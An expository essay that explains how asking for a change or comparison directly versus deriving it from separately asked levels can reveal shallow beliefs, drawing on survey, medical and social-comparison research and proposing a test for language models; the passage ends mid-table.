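# Using disagreement between question formats to find where a language model's beliefs are shallow

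## Two ways to ask for the same quantity

A questioner can find out how much something has changed, or which of two things is larger, in two ways. They can ask directly, for example whether the economy has improved since last year or which of two rivers is longer, or they can ask for each value separately and compare the replies. Psychologists compare the two methods to study human judgment, and the same comparison works on language models. If the two methods produce systematically different answers, the respondent may have answered an easier question than the one asked.

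Someone might rate the economy at 20 out of 100 for last year and 30 out of 100 for today. On those ratings it has improved by 10 points but is still in poor shape. When asked whether the economy has got better or worse, the same person will say "better" if they compare the two years. But they will say "worse" if they silently answer "Is it good now?" instead, because they will think of something like 30 out of 100.

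A *level* is the value of one thing at one time, such as a river's length or a president's approval rating this year. The *direct answer* is the reply to a single question that asks for a change or comparison between levels. The *derived answer* is the same change or comparison, which the tester computes from levels the respondent gave in reply to separate questions. The *gap* is the direct answer minus the derived answer. For the person above, the derived answer is +10 points, so if their direct answer is −10, the gap is −10 − 10 = −20 points. When the direct question allows only "better" or "worse", a gap means that the two answers disagree about direction.

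Why should the two answers match at all? Write $t_1$ for the earlier level, $t_2$ for the later one and $D$ for the direct answer. Comerford and Soll (2025), in *Partisan bias, attribute substitution, and the benefits of an indirect format*, who put both kinds of question to American survey respondents, start from the standard that

$$D = (t_2 - t_1) + \text{noise},$$

since both sides are one respondent's estimate of one change. This is close to a requirement on choices that Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, his Nobel lecture, calls invariance: irrelevant features of a description should not alter what a person prefers. There is no general rule for deciding when two problems are "the same", and Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky got round this by counting only pairs that people themselves, on reflection, regard as effectively identical. Most people who saw their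 own 20, their own 30 and their own "worse" on one page would probably agree that something had gone wrong.

People answer carelessly, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. The derived answer also comes from two replies, while the direct answer comes from one. If each level has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the levels has error variance $2\sigma^2$. A gap between the direct and derived answers on a single question therefore means little. But noise alone should put the direct answer above the derived one about as often as below it, so a gap that is mostly in one direction over many questions needs another explanation.

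The derived change can be correct even if both levels are wrong. Suppose the correct ratings of the economy are 20 and then 30. A gloomy respondent who marks every year down by 15 points will give 5 and then 15, but the derived change is still 10 because subtraction removes the bias, which would remain in a direct answer about the change. This works only when the bias adds the same amount to both levels. A respondent who halves every rating will give 10 and then 15, for a derived change of 5, which has the right direction but is too small.

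### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, named the swap in the economy example *attribute substitution*. It occurs when a person who has to judge one attribute of a thing (the target attribute) instead judges a related attribute that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute) and gives the result as the answer, usually without noticing. For instance, people asked what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year may answer according to how easily they can recall a quick breakup.

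Kahneman's evidence includes an experiment about a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., whom a short sketch describes as orderly, rather dull in his writing, fond of science fiction and not much interested in other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The experimenters had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so resemblance and field size were negatively correlated (a rank correlation of −0.65). They had also told the third group that the sketch came from unreliable tests Tom took in high school. With such poor evidence, a sensible ranking by probability should follow field size. The third group's ranking instead followed resemblance almost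 perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

Kahneman thinks these participants understood the question but failed to notice that they had answered a different one. When people do notice, he says, they adjust the answer or drop it. Another possible explanation is that the participants took "likely" to mean "similar" and answered the question as they understood it. Kahneman grants that this happens with some questions, but thinks it very unlikely that educated people take probability to be the same thing as similarity.

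According to Comerford and Soll, answering a question about change properly takes three steps. The respondent has to judge the target (conditions today), judge the reference point (conditions a year ago), and then compare the two. A respondent asked directly about the change may stop after the first step and report that judgment as if it were a trend. Asking about each level separately makes it much harder to stop early, because the respondent has to give both judgments and the tester compares them. A question about which of two rivers is longer has the same structure. In that case, the respondent may skip steps by using a *shortcut*, a surface cue, such as which river is more famous, that settles the answer without any use of the lengths.

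A respondent who is asked whether things have got better may stop early and answer only whether they are good now. That answer will often be right anyway. The table covers four economies and a respondent who always makes this substitution.

| Last year | Today | Derived answer | Answer to "Is it good now?", given as a trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | better | worse | yes |
| 30 | 20 | worse | worse | no |
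| 80 | 90 | better | better | no |
| 90 | 80 | worse | better | yes |

In two of the four cases the substitute gives the correct direction, so a tester can't tell from the answer that the respondent made no comparison. The tester can detect the substitution only when the level and the change point in opposite directions, as in a weak economy that is recovering or a strong one that is slipping. A test needs many such cases, because finding no gaps on the others is weak evidence that the respondent compared anything.

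A wrong direct answer does not mean that the respondent lacked the facts. Kahneman and Frederick recall a 1969 survey of 84 people at psychology meetings, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. Their quick guesses about sample sizes and replication were far from correct, though most of them could have worked out the right answers with a simple calculation. Asking both ways is useful because it can catch cases where a respondent has the relevant knowledge but does not use it.

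### What "belief" can mean for a language model

We would naturally say that the two ratings show what the person in the economy example really believes about the trend, and that "worse" was a slip. To say anything similar about a language model, we need to define what it means for the model to believe something, and if the test uses only the model's outputs, the definition must too.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a suitable notion of belief, which he calls belief\* and which makes no commitment to consciousness. Roughly, a language model has a belief\* that P if it consistently outputs P when asked about P, and also tends to output P, or what follows from P, when P is relevant to another question. It should rarely output the opposite or an answer like "I don't know", and this pattern should be fairly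 stable unless new evidence turns up. Schwitzgebel leaves the conditions vague on purpose because the everyday notion of belief is vague too.

His example of a failure happens to contain a direct and a derived answer in one reply. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now well out of date, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron. It then worked out that the element must have atomic number 27, listed manganese, iron and cobalt with their correct numbers, 25 to 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. The model had the facts it needed for the right answer, but its first answer did not depend on them.

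In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues planted false facts in a language model and measured how deeply it "believed" them. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. To test whether the model did more than repeat this, they had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether the false temperature shaped the results. Some planted facts passed one kind of check and failed another. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

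A *shallow belief* is an answer that the model gives under one wording but that does not shape its answers to questions that depend on it. A *grounded belief* rests on the relevant facts and holds across the questions that depend on it. Slocum and colleagues also examine the model's internals to see whether it represents a planted fact the way it represents true ones. From outputs alone, we can directly observe whether an answer holds across questions, but we can only infer whether it rests on the relevant facts.

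A gap is evidence that at least one of three answers, the direct one or the two levels, is shallow, but the gap alone doesn't identify which. Attribute substitution suggests that the direct answer is the weak one, but a model could also know which river is longer and still give poor figures for the lengths.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether "belief" in this thin sense helps predict what a model will output. They used 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Models had to give a probability in response to some prompts and make a decision in response to others, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder used a model's replies to some of the prompts to infer one hidden number per case,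 a degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining replies. For highly capable models, these predictions put pairs of replies in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often required a higher probability before acting if the prompt presented the same decision as a bet. Such effects of wording were largely absent in the strongest models.

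That is a reason, though not a very strong one, to expect smaller gaps from the best current models. All 16 prompts about a case concerned the same uncertain fact, such as whether the patient has the disease. In the forecasting setting, that fact was which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher average result. But no prompt asked for the result in each condition separately, so the study could not compare a derived answer with the direct ones. A model that used the same shortcut for every comparison could still have looked consistent.

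Philosophers and researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train these models from start to finish to predict tokens, which are fragments of text, any beliefs a model had would be about the statistics of tokens and not about economies or rivers. Goldstein and Levinstein argue tentatively that models may have beliefs, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends everyday talk of what a model knows or believes, provided that these words don't imply strong metaphysical claims. Keeling and Street (2024) raise a more awkward worry for testers in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but think that the experimental techniques for measuring them may not do so accurately.

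A tester can leave open whether language models have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" largely for this reason. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, check whether a model endorses a proposition, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it, and they say their argument does not require settling whether models have beliefs. People who object to attributing beliefs to models also tend to assume that human beliefs are tidier than they are. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes a listener who objected to a speaker's use of "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. The two-format test needs only the working definition of belief, which is that an answer given under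 one wording determines the answers that depend on it.

### Coherence, accuracy and honesty

A set of answers is *coherent* if all of them could be true together. Probabilities are coherent if they fit a single probability distribution. Answers are *accurate* if they match the facts, and *honest* if they match what the speaker believes. A set of answers can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, suppose a tester asks Anna, Ben and Clara for the lengths of the Danube (about 2,850 km) and the Rhine (about 1,230 km) and then, separately, which river is longer.

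Anna knows the facts and lies carefully. She says that the Rhine is 3,000 km long, that the Danube is 1,000 km long, and that the Rhine is longer. Her answers are coherent, but they are all false and she believes none of them.

Ben is sincere throughout. His best guesses are 1,500 km for the Danube and 1,000 km for the Rhine. When the tester asks which is longer, he says the Rhine because it comes to mind first. All three answers are false, and the third contradicts the first two.

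Clara wrongly believes that the Rhine is longer than the Danube and wants to mislead the tester, so she says that the Danube is longer, which is true. She makes up the two lengths without much thought and happens to give the Rhine the larger one. Her direct answer is accurate, but it is neither honest nor coherent with her figures. Incoherent answers can't all be accurate, because answers that are all true are consistent with each other.

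The gap measures coherence. Ben has a gap although he never lied, and Anna, the most skilful liar of the three, has none. When answers contradict one another, at least one must be wrong, but a tester who has no access to the facts cannot tell which.

Researchers who study belief in language models also distinguish coherence from accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, list them as separate conditions that a state inside a model must meet to count as belief-like. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) removes accuracy as a factor by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so the test measures only whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. Size alone did not make models more consistent on this test, but further training on code and mathematical text did.

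Honesty is harder to measure than either, because the tester has to compare a model's statement with its belief. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception requires *knowingly* misleading someone, and MASK, a well-known test of lying in language models, depends on the tester being able to elicit what a model believes.

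## What the test showed in people

Comerford and Soll asked more than 2,000 Americans both kinds of question in four surveys. Two surveys, in 2012, were about the national economy, which was weak but recovering from a deep recession, so the level and the change pointed in opposite directions. The other two, in 2019, were about the popularity of Donald Trump and Joe Biden, with the correct answers taken from opinion polls.

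### A weak economy that was recovering

In April 2012, Comerford and Soll randomly assigned 518 people to one of the two formats. People in the direct group said whether the country's finances had got better or worse over the past year, and whether they would get better or worse over the next. People in the indirect group rated conditions in the country a year ago, now and a year from now, from "very bad times" to "very good times", and the researchers calculated the changes from these ratings. Both groups answered on nine-point scales, so to make the groups comparable, Comerford and Soll reduced every answer to "better", "same" or "worse".

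| | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming year, direct answer | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Coming year, derived answer | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Past year, direct answer | 24% | 23% | 53% |
| Past year, derived answer | 44% | 39% | 17% |

People who answered directly forecast improvement and decline in equal numbers. In the indirect group, forecasts of improvement outnumbered forecasts of decline by almost ten to one. More than half of the direct group thought the economy had got worse over the past year, although unemployment had fallen from 9 to 8.2 percent. Unemployment fell again, to 7.5 percent, over the year people were forecasting.

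Noise can't explain this pattern, because random ratings would have come out as "worse" about as often as "better". A coarse scale is a more serious worry, since someone who sees a slight change may give both years the same rating. That could explain the rise in "same" in the indirect group and some of the drop in "worse", but not the rise in "better".

Democrats and Republicans also differed less in the derived format than in the direct one. People usually describe the economy more favorably when their party is in power, and President Obama, a Democrat, was in office at the time. Comerford and Soll scored each answer as 1 for better, 0 for same and −1 for worse. On direct forecasts, Democrats averaged +0.41 and Republicans −0.44, a difference of 0.85. On derived forecasts, the averages were +0.65 and +0.49, a difference of 0.16. For the past year, the difference between the parties was 0.74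 in direct answers and 0.36 in derived ones. Democrats, like Republicans, were gloomier in the direct format, which Comerford and Soll take as evidence that people weren't deliberately answering in their party's favor.

This seems to be because party loyalty shifts all of a person's ratings in the same direction, and subtracting one rating from another removes the shift. In the indirect group, being a Democrat correlated at 0.50 with the average of a person's current and future ratings, but at only 0.12 with the derived change between them. In the direct group, it correlated at 0.46 with the forecast change, so direct forecasts of change were about as partisan as ratings of the level. The correlations for the past year followed the same order, but the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Comerford and Soll also point to older polls on President George H. W. Bush's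 handling of the economy. Democrats always rated him lower than Republicans did, but his ratings changed by similar amounts in both parties from one poll to the next.

### Polls with known answers

Each person in the April 2012 survey saw only one format, so the researchers could compare groups but could not calculate a gap for any individual. In the surveys about politicians, everyone answered in both formats. In May 2019, 1,177 Republicans and Democrats estimated how far Trump's approval rating had moved in a year, and another 507 estimated how far Biden's favorability rating had moved in three months. Participants first read how the polling firm Gallup measures these ratings and took a short quiz on it. For the direct answer, they said whether the rating had gone up or down and then by how many points. For the derived answer, they estimated how many out of every 100 Americans approved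 of Trump, or thought well of Biden, at the start and end of that period.

Trump's rating had in fact risen by 4 points, and Biden's had fallen by 3. The table gives each format's typical error, calculated as the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

| | Direct answer | Derived answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, change over a year | 18.4 points | 10.5 points |
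| Biden, change over three months | 27.7 points | 16.3 points |

These results are better than one might expect, since a derived answer combines the noise of two replies. But neither format did well. Guessing that each man had gone up by one point would have been wrong by only 3 points for Trump and 4 for Biden. The surveys made large errors more likely by not letting people answer that nothing had changed. Even so, Democrats answering directly put Biden's rise at 19 points on average, when his rating had slipped. Their derived answers were closer to the truth but still wrong, so a derived answer is useful for comparison, but a tester should not treat it as correct.

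Comerford and Soll make only cautious claims about accuracy. Across all their surveys, they could check answers about only five outcomes, and three of these were changes in the same recovering economy. A format that made people more optimistic for any reason would have looked accurate on those three. The polls are a better check because one rating rose and the other fell, but they add only two cases.

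### How much weight the past gets

A gap by itself leaves open what the respondent did instead of comparing. If people report a level as though it were a change, the gap should depend on the level. People who think that Trump's ratings are poor should give direct answers below their derived ones, and people who think that his ratings are good should give direct answers above them. Comerford and Soll registered this prediction before they collected the data on politicians. To test it, they fitted the following equation to the answers of all the respondents in each survey:

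$$D = a + b\,(t_2 - t_1) + c\,\frac{t_1 + t_2}{2} + \text{error}.$$

As before, $D$ is the direct answer and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two levels; $a$ is a constant. The coefficient $b$ measures how much the direct answer rises for each unit increase in the derived change. The coefficient $c$ is the *level effect*, the influence of the overall level on the direct answer with the derived change held fixed. If people made the comparison properly, $b$ would be 1 and both $a$ and $c$ would be 0.

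For Trump, $b$ was 0.575, $c$ was 0.584 and $a$ was −25.5. Suppose two people both think his approval rose by 4 points, but one thinks it went from 38 to 42 and the other from 58 to 62. The equation predicts a direct answer of about 0 from the first person and about +12 from the second. For Biden, $b$ was 1.144, $c$ was 0.417 and $a$ was −16.1, so the level mattered there too.

We can rewrite the equation to show what people did with each of the two levels. Collecting the terms in $t_2$ and in $t_1$ gives

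$$D = a + \left(b + \frac{c}{2}\right) t_2 + \left(\frac{c}{2} - b\right) t_1 + \text{error}.$$

The direct answer is now a weighted sum of the present and the past. In a true difference, the weights are equal and opposite, such as +1 and −1. The level effect $c$ is the sum of the two weights, so it is zero exactly when they are equal and opposite. If people ignored the past, the weight on $t_1$ would be zero and $c$ would equal $2b$.

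For Trump, the weights are $0.575 + 0.292 = +0.87$ on the present and $0.292 - 0.575 = -0.28$ on the past, so the past counted about a third as much as the present. For Biden, the weights are +1.35 and −0.94, so the past counted about 70 percent as much. People considered where the ratings had started but gave it too little weight.

The answers about Biden were better balanced, but the two surveys differ in too many ways to show why. The Biden survey covered three months instead of a year, and everyone answered the direct question first. It also included a tricky attention check that removed 476 people, almost half of the participants. Those who remained may have read more carefully and so been less prone to substitution.

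The level effect also leaves most of the variation in people's direct answers unexplained. Adding the level to the equation raised the share of variation explained from 10 to 19 percent for Trump and from 40 to 44 percent for Biden.

This kind of regression could give a positive $c$ even without substitution, because the derived change is a noisy measure of the trend a person perceives. If people who give high levels also tend to see larger improvements, the level could pick up some of the perceived change that the noisy measure missed. This is not much of a problem for the surveys about politicians, where the derived change and the level were almost uncorrelated (0.02 for Trump and −0.09 for Biden).

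In the last survey, from June 2012, Comerford and Soll asked 610 people to rate business conditions now and a year ahead from 0 to 100, and also to say directly whether conditions would be better or worse. They randomized the order of the formats and matched the wording more closely than in April. The level effect appeared again. Among people whose ratings implied the same direction of change, those whose ratings were 50 points higher gave direct forecasts about 0.45 higher on a scale from −1 to 1. Noise is more of a problem here, because the level and the derived forecast had a correlation of 0.28, so part of the effect could come from noise. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for the size of the derived change as well as its direction, and allowed for a curved relationship. Party differences were again smaller in derived forecasts than in direct ones, but the gap between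 the formats was only just statistically significant.

### Patients who judge their own recovery

Doctors often ask patients directly whether they have got better since a treatment began, and medical researchers call the reply a transition rating. Researchers can compare it with a derived answer by having patients fill in the same health questionnaire before and after treatment. These patients report the earlier level at the time, whereas Comerford and Soll's respondents had to remember it.

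The two answers often disagree. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, studied 169 people with rheumatoid arthritis whose doctors had stepped up their treatment. At each of two visits, patients rated their own health and also rated descriptions of people with mild, moderate and severe arthritis. The researchers placed each patient in the category whose description had the rating closest to the patient's own. By this measure 23 patients had got worse, but 11 of the 23 said their arthritis had improved. The correlation between this measure and patients' own reports of change, called transition ratings, was between 0.19 and 0.28, depending on the scoring. Ward and colleagues consider this good enough to support the use of transition ratings. Their three categories are crude, which would lower the correlation even if patients judged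 their progress well.

Researchers use much the same test as Comerford and Soll to find out whether patients who are asked how much they have changed report their present state instead. In *A critical look at transition ratings*, Guyatt, Norman and colleagues (2002) examined three studies that had collected both transition ratings and quality-of-life questionnaires. They argued that unbiased ratings should correlate equally strongly, but in opposite directions, with patients' states before and after treatment. If the ratings correlate more strongly with the state after treatment, they have *present state bias*.

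Terluin, Fromy and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of present state bias on minimal important change estimates*, turn this into a number, $q$, which runs from 0 for no bias to 1 for complete bias. They suppose that the change a patient perceives is a mixture of two quantities:

$$q\,(t_2 - \bar{t}_1) + (1 - q)(t_2 - t_1) = t_2 - (1 - q)\,t_1 - q\,\bar{t}_1,$$

where $\bar{t}_1$ is the average starting level of all the patients. The term $t_2 - t_1$ is the patient's true change. The term $t_2 - \bar{t}_1$ is what remains when patients have lost track of where they started. They still need some starting point to turn a state into a change, and Terluin and colleagues assume that their guesses scatter around the group's average.

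In this formula, the present has a weight of 1 and the past has a weight of $-(1-q)$. A researcher who has estimated the two weights can therefore recover the bias as

$$q = 1 + \frac{\text{weight on the past}}{\text{weight on the present}}.$$

Comerford and Soll's weights give a $q$ of about 0.67 for Trump and 0.31 for Biden. These averages don't show whether everyone shared the bias. Two thirds of the respondents could have ignored Trump's past ratings while the rest compared properly, or all of them could have given those ratings too little weight.

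Studies of patients disagree about how strong the bias is. Grøvle, Haugen and colleagues (2014) followed 380 people with sciatica for two years and found that patients' current state strongly influenced their ratings of change over both 3 and 24 months. Terluin, Pua and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the minimal important change of single-item measures*, found an even clearer case in 411 people who had a knee replaced. When patients rated the change in their pain six months after surgery, the estimated $q$ was 0.87, meaning that their earlier pain had only 13 percent of the weight of their current pain. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.99, and the statistical model failed to converge in more than a third of the resampled data sets used to calculate that interval. A second version of the analysis gave a similar estimate, 0.81.

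Meyer, Richter and Raspe (2013), in *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*, found little bias towards the present. After about three weeks in German rehabilitation clinics for heart, muscle or joint problems, just under 200 patients rated how their sleep, physical functioning and bodily complaints had changed. In a regression of these ratings on the patients' states before and after treatment, the two states had nearly equal and opposite weights. The simple correlations were less balanced. For sleep, for example, the ratings correlated 0.31 with the state afterwards and only −0.15 with the state before. But patients who slept well before treatment also tended to sleep well after it, so each of these correlations mixes the two influences.

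| Judgment of change | Weight on the present | Weight on the past | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's approval (Comerford and Soll) | +0.87 | −0.28 | 0.67 |
| Biden's favorability (Comerford and Soll) | +1.35 | −0.94 | 0.31 |
| Sleep (Meyer and colleagues) | +0.58 | −0.48 | 0.18 |
| Physical functioning (Meyer and colleagues) | +0.51 | −0.49 | 0.04 |
| Bodily complaints (Meyer and colleagues) | +0.49 | −0.41 | 0.15 |

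These values of $q$ are only roughly comparable. Meyer and colleagues' weights are in standardized units, and scores varied a little less after treatment than before, so the true values of $q$ for their patients are probably somewhat higher. Terluin and colleagues' figure for knee pain comes from a model designed to separate a patient's true state from errors in the answers. The simple regressions do not separate the two.

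Two differences could explain why the rehabilitation patients did so much better than the knee patients. They had to look back only three weeks, to a memorable event, their arrival at the clinic. They also answered specific questions, such as how their disturbed sleep had changed, whereas most studies ask for one overall rating. Meyer and colleagues could not test the effect of the specific questions because they had no group that gave a single overall rating.

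The researchers found that patients could remember their earlier state fairly well. A second group, chosen at random, rated at discharge how they had been on arrival, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 to 0.82 with the ones they had given at the time. Subtracting the remembered level from the present one gave a result that agreed better with the measured change (correlations of 0.60 to 0.71) than the direct ratings did (0.38 to 0.48). Some of that advantage is automatic, because the remembered change and the measured change are both calculated from the same present score. The result still suggests that people can have usable knowledge of the past that their direct answers don't fully reflect. Even with balanced weights, the direct ratings were not good measures of change, since the states before and after treatment together explained only about 15 to 25 percent of the variation in them.

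Terluin and colleagues' 2024 simulation tested what happens when researchers unknowingly use biased transition ratings. Researchers often use these ratings to work out the smallest improvement on a questionnaire that patients regard as important. Terluin and colleagues created 3,240 artificial samples of 2,000 patients each, with known values for this threshold and for the strength of the bias, and checked which statistical methods could recover the threshold.

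Some methods require the weights on the past and the present to be equal and opposite, and these became much less precise as the bias grew. When Terluin and colleagues let the same methods estimate the two weights freely, the methods recovered the threshold at every level of bias. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 30, the mean squared error of one method under complete bias was 15.6 with the requirement and 0.16 without it. A biased direct answer can therefore still be useful, as long as the analyst does not assume it measures a difference.

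The simulation shows what follows if the bias has the form the researchers gave it, but not whether real patients think this way. It assumes that patients who have lost track of their starting point are right about it on average. If most of them remember their illness as worse than it was, the estimated threshold will be wrong. Terluin and colleagues say there is currently no way to check this from questionnaire data.

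### Comparing oneself with others

Psychologists have also used the two formats to study the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average on many desirable traits. Chambers and Windschitl review this work in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*. A researcher can ask "How creative are you compared with your coworkers?", or ask "How creative are you?" and "How creative are your coworkers?" and subtract the second rating from the first. Both formats show the effect, but it tends to be larger when people make the comparison directly.

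In a 1999 study by the psychologist Justin Kruger, people who compared themselves directly with others rated themselves above average at easy things, such as using a computer mouse, and below average at hard ones, such as programming. The usual explanation for errors in direct comparisons, that people like to think well of themselves, does not account for the low ratings. Both results are what we would expect if people answered "Am I good at this?" and forgot that others also find using a mouse easy and programming hard.

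The weights support the same conclusion. Yechiel Klar and Eilath Giladi asked students how content they were compared with other students. According to *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, by Windschitl, Kruger and Simms, the answers closely followed how content the students thought they were, and had almost nothing to do with how content they thought others were. In terms of the regression above, the students' rating of others had a weight near zero.

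If something raises or lowers both levels by the same amount, the difference between them should not change, but a person who looks at only one level will think it does. Windschitl and colleagues tested this by asking 89 students to imagine a course in which they wanted to finish in the top half of the class, and to judge how various events would affect their chances. In one event, the instructor would give everybody an exam meant for graduate students. Seventy students thought this would hurt their chances, 17 thought it would make no difference and 2 thought it would help. A harder exam can hurt some students more than others, but half the class will still finish in the top half, so it can't lower everyone's chances. Events that helped the whole class, such as an easy exam, made students more hopeful.

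This experiment is in one respect stronger evidence than Comerford and Soll's regressions, because Windschitl and colleagues changed the circumstances themselves. The regressions compared people who already held different views about the level, and such people may differ in other ways too. But the students in the experiment did not give separate figures for themselves and their classmates, so there are no derived answers to compare with the direct ones.

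People may neglect others because they think about themselves more readily (egocentrism), or because they concentrate on whatever the question is about and neglect what it is being compared with (focalism). Researchers can separate these explanations by reversing the question. Chambers and Windschitl describe a study in which Richard Eiser and colleagues asked students how well they would do in an exam compared with typical students. The answers followed the students' expectations for themselves and showed no significant relation to their expectations for others. When the question was how typical students would do compared with them, their expectations for themselves still mattered, but so did their expectations for others, and the answers were less biased.

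Giladi and Klar found a similar error when people weren't judging themselves. People who compared a randomly chosen song with the rest of a set of good songs tended to rate it above the others. Since the song could have been any of them, this can't be right on average. In sets of poor items, people tended to rate a randomly chosen item below the average. They seem to have judged whether the item was good, though they were asked whether it was better than the rest.

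Unequal weights are not always a mistake. Chambers and Windschitl note that people can rationally rely more on what they know about themselves if they know much less about others.

### Which easier question people answered

Comerford and Soll leave open which question their respondents answered in place of the one about change. Respondents may have answered "Is the economy good now?", or they may have consulted their feelings about the economy or whatever first came to mind about it. The level effect shows that something that shaped people's judgments of the level also shaped their direct judgments of change, but it could have been any of these.

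The differences matter for predicting when people will go wrong. Some economists think people who forecast the economy are really answering "What news have you heard about the economy recently?" During a recovery, the latest news may be good while the economy is still in poor shape. People who relied on the news would say the economy was getting better, while people who relied on its current state would say it was getting worse. Comerford and Soll did not measure what news people had heard, so their surveys cannot show which of the two people relied on.

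## Asking a model both ways and measuring the gap

Language models are in some ways easier to test than people. A survey respondent who has just said that a president's approval rating fell may then give before and after ratings that match that answer, but a tester can ask a model each question in a new session, so earlier answers can't affect later ones. The tester can also repeat each question fifty times and cover hundreds of items chosen to suit the test. However, a model's answers can shift with details of wording that few people would notice, so a careless test will produce gaps that have nothing to do with how the model makes comparisons.

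No published study appears to ask language models directly about changes over time and compare the replies with the levels they give when asked separately. The closest work is about comparisons between two things. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten small and medium-sized open models which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. They did the same for nine other quantities, including building height, country population and chili pepper heat. Much of the procedure below follows theirs, with changes where their design leaves room for other explanations.

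*ChronoCulture* (2026) has models predict how people in a given country answered a survey question in different years. It collects these levels but doesn't ask the models directly about the change. In examples from Morocco and Egypt, the predictions for an older and a newer survey were identical, although the real answers had changed substantially. The change derived from those predictions is zero, so a gap could come from poor levels as easily as from a poor direct answer.

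### Choosing the quantity

The two formats should be equivalent by arithmetic. If one building is 200 meters tall and another is 150, the difference is 50 meters. Meters and percentages of a population have fixed meanings, but "good" may mean different things in two separate sessions, so ratings are less safe. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of people's verdicts on chatbots, likewise distinguishes choosing between two answers side by side, which requires no standard in mind, from rating a single answer, which requires a standard that can drift.

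When the model is uncertain, the two formats can disagree even if it has made no mistake. Suppose it is sure that one town has 10,000 people, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that another has 9,000 and a 40 percent chance that it has 20,000. The second town's expected population is 13,400, so a tester comparing expected values will conclude that it is larger, but the first town is more likely to be the larger one. Asking for the expected difference in both formats avoids this conflict, because the expected difference always equals the difference between the expected levels. Choosing facts on which the model's estimates don't vary widely also helps.

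Both kinds of question must refer to the same quantity. Lehmann and colleagues asked for the population of each city "including its metropolitan area", but in their comparison questions they asked only which city had the larger population. Madrid has more residents than Paris within the city limits, but Paris has more in its metropolitan area, so a model could answer both kinds of question correctly and still appear inconsistent. For countries, they specified 2023 when asking for a value but gave no year when asking for a comparison.

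Units need the same care. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked open models questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models made most of their errors when the two quantities were close. Their preferences depended heavily on which number and which unit was larger, and less on the actual lengths than if they had converted the units correctly.

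In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) rewrote the quantities in simple word problems without changing their values, for instance 2 m as 200 cm. Most of the five systems tested handled the new units well, but Mistral Small 4 fell from 98 percent correct to 70 percent. Many of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. If the level questions use meters and the comparison uses feet, an error of this kind will look like a gap.

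A tester who has to use a rating scale should use the same one throughout. Changing one feature at a time will show how much the scale matters, as in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), which uses 40 pairs of scales that differ only in format, range or sign. Coarse answers can also hide a small change, because rounding will often make the two levels equal and the derived change zero. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, tended to give whole numbers when estimating the age at which people learn a word, even when decimals were allowed.

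### What a change of unit does to people's forecasts

Experiments on stock market forecasts show that people can give different answers in two units even when the conversion is exact. A return is the percentage change in a price. With $p_0$ for today's price and $p_1$ for the price a month from now,

$$\text{return} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0}.$$

Anyone who knows today's price can turn a price forecast into a return forecast. If today's price is 100 and the forecast price is 102, the forecast return is 2 percent.

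Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, asked about 250 German students to forecast seven stock market series. Half the students forecast future prices and half forecast returns. The return forecasts were higher than those implied by the price forecasts when a series had been rising, and lower when it had been falling. Asking for returns apparently led people to extend the past trend further.

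Three later experiments by Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016), reported in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, had a different result. In all three, people who gave returns were more optimistic than people who gave prices. The researchers showed students charts of artificial assets, half drawn from a distribution with a positive average return and half from one with a negative average. They also asked finance professionals to forecast the German share index, the DAX.

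| Participants | Task | Extra optimism when asked for returns |
|---|---|---|
| 179 students, fixed pay | 10 charts each | 2.4 percentage points a month |
| 169 students, pay for accuracy | 20 charts each | 1.9 percentage points a month |
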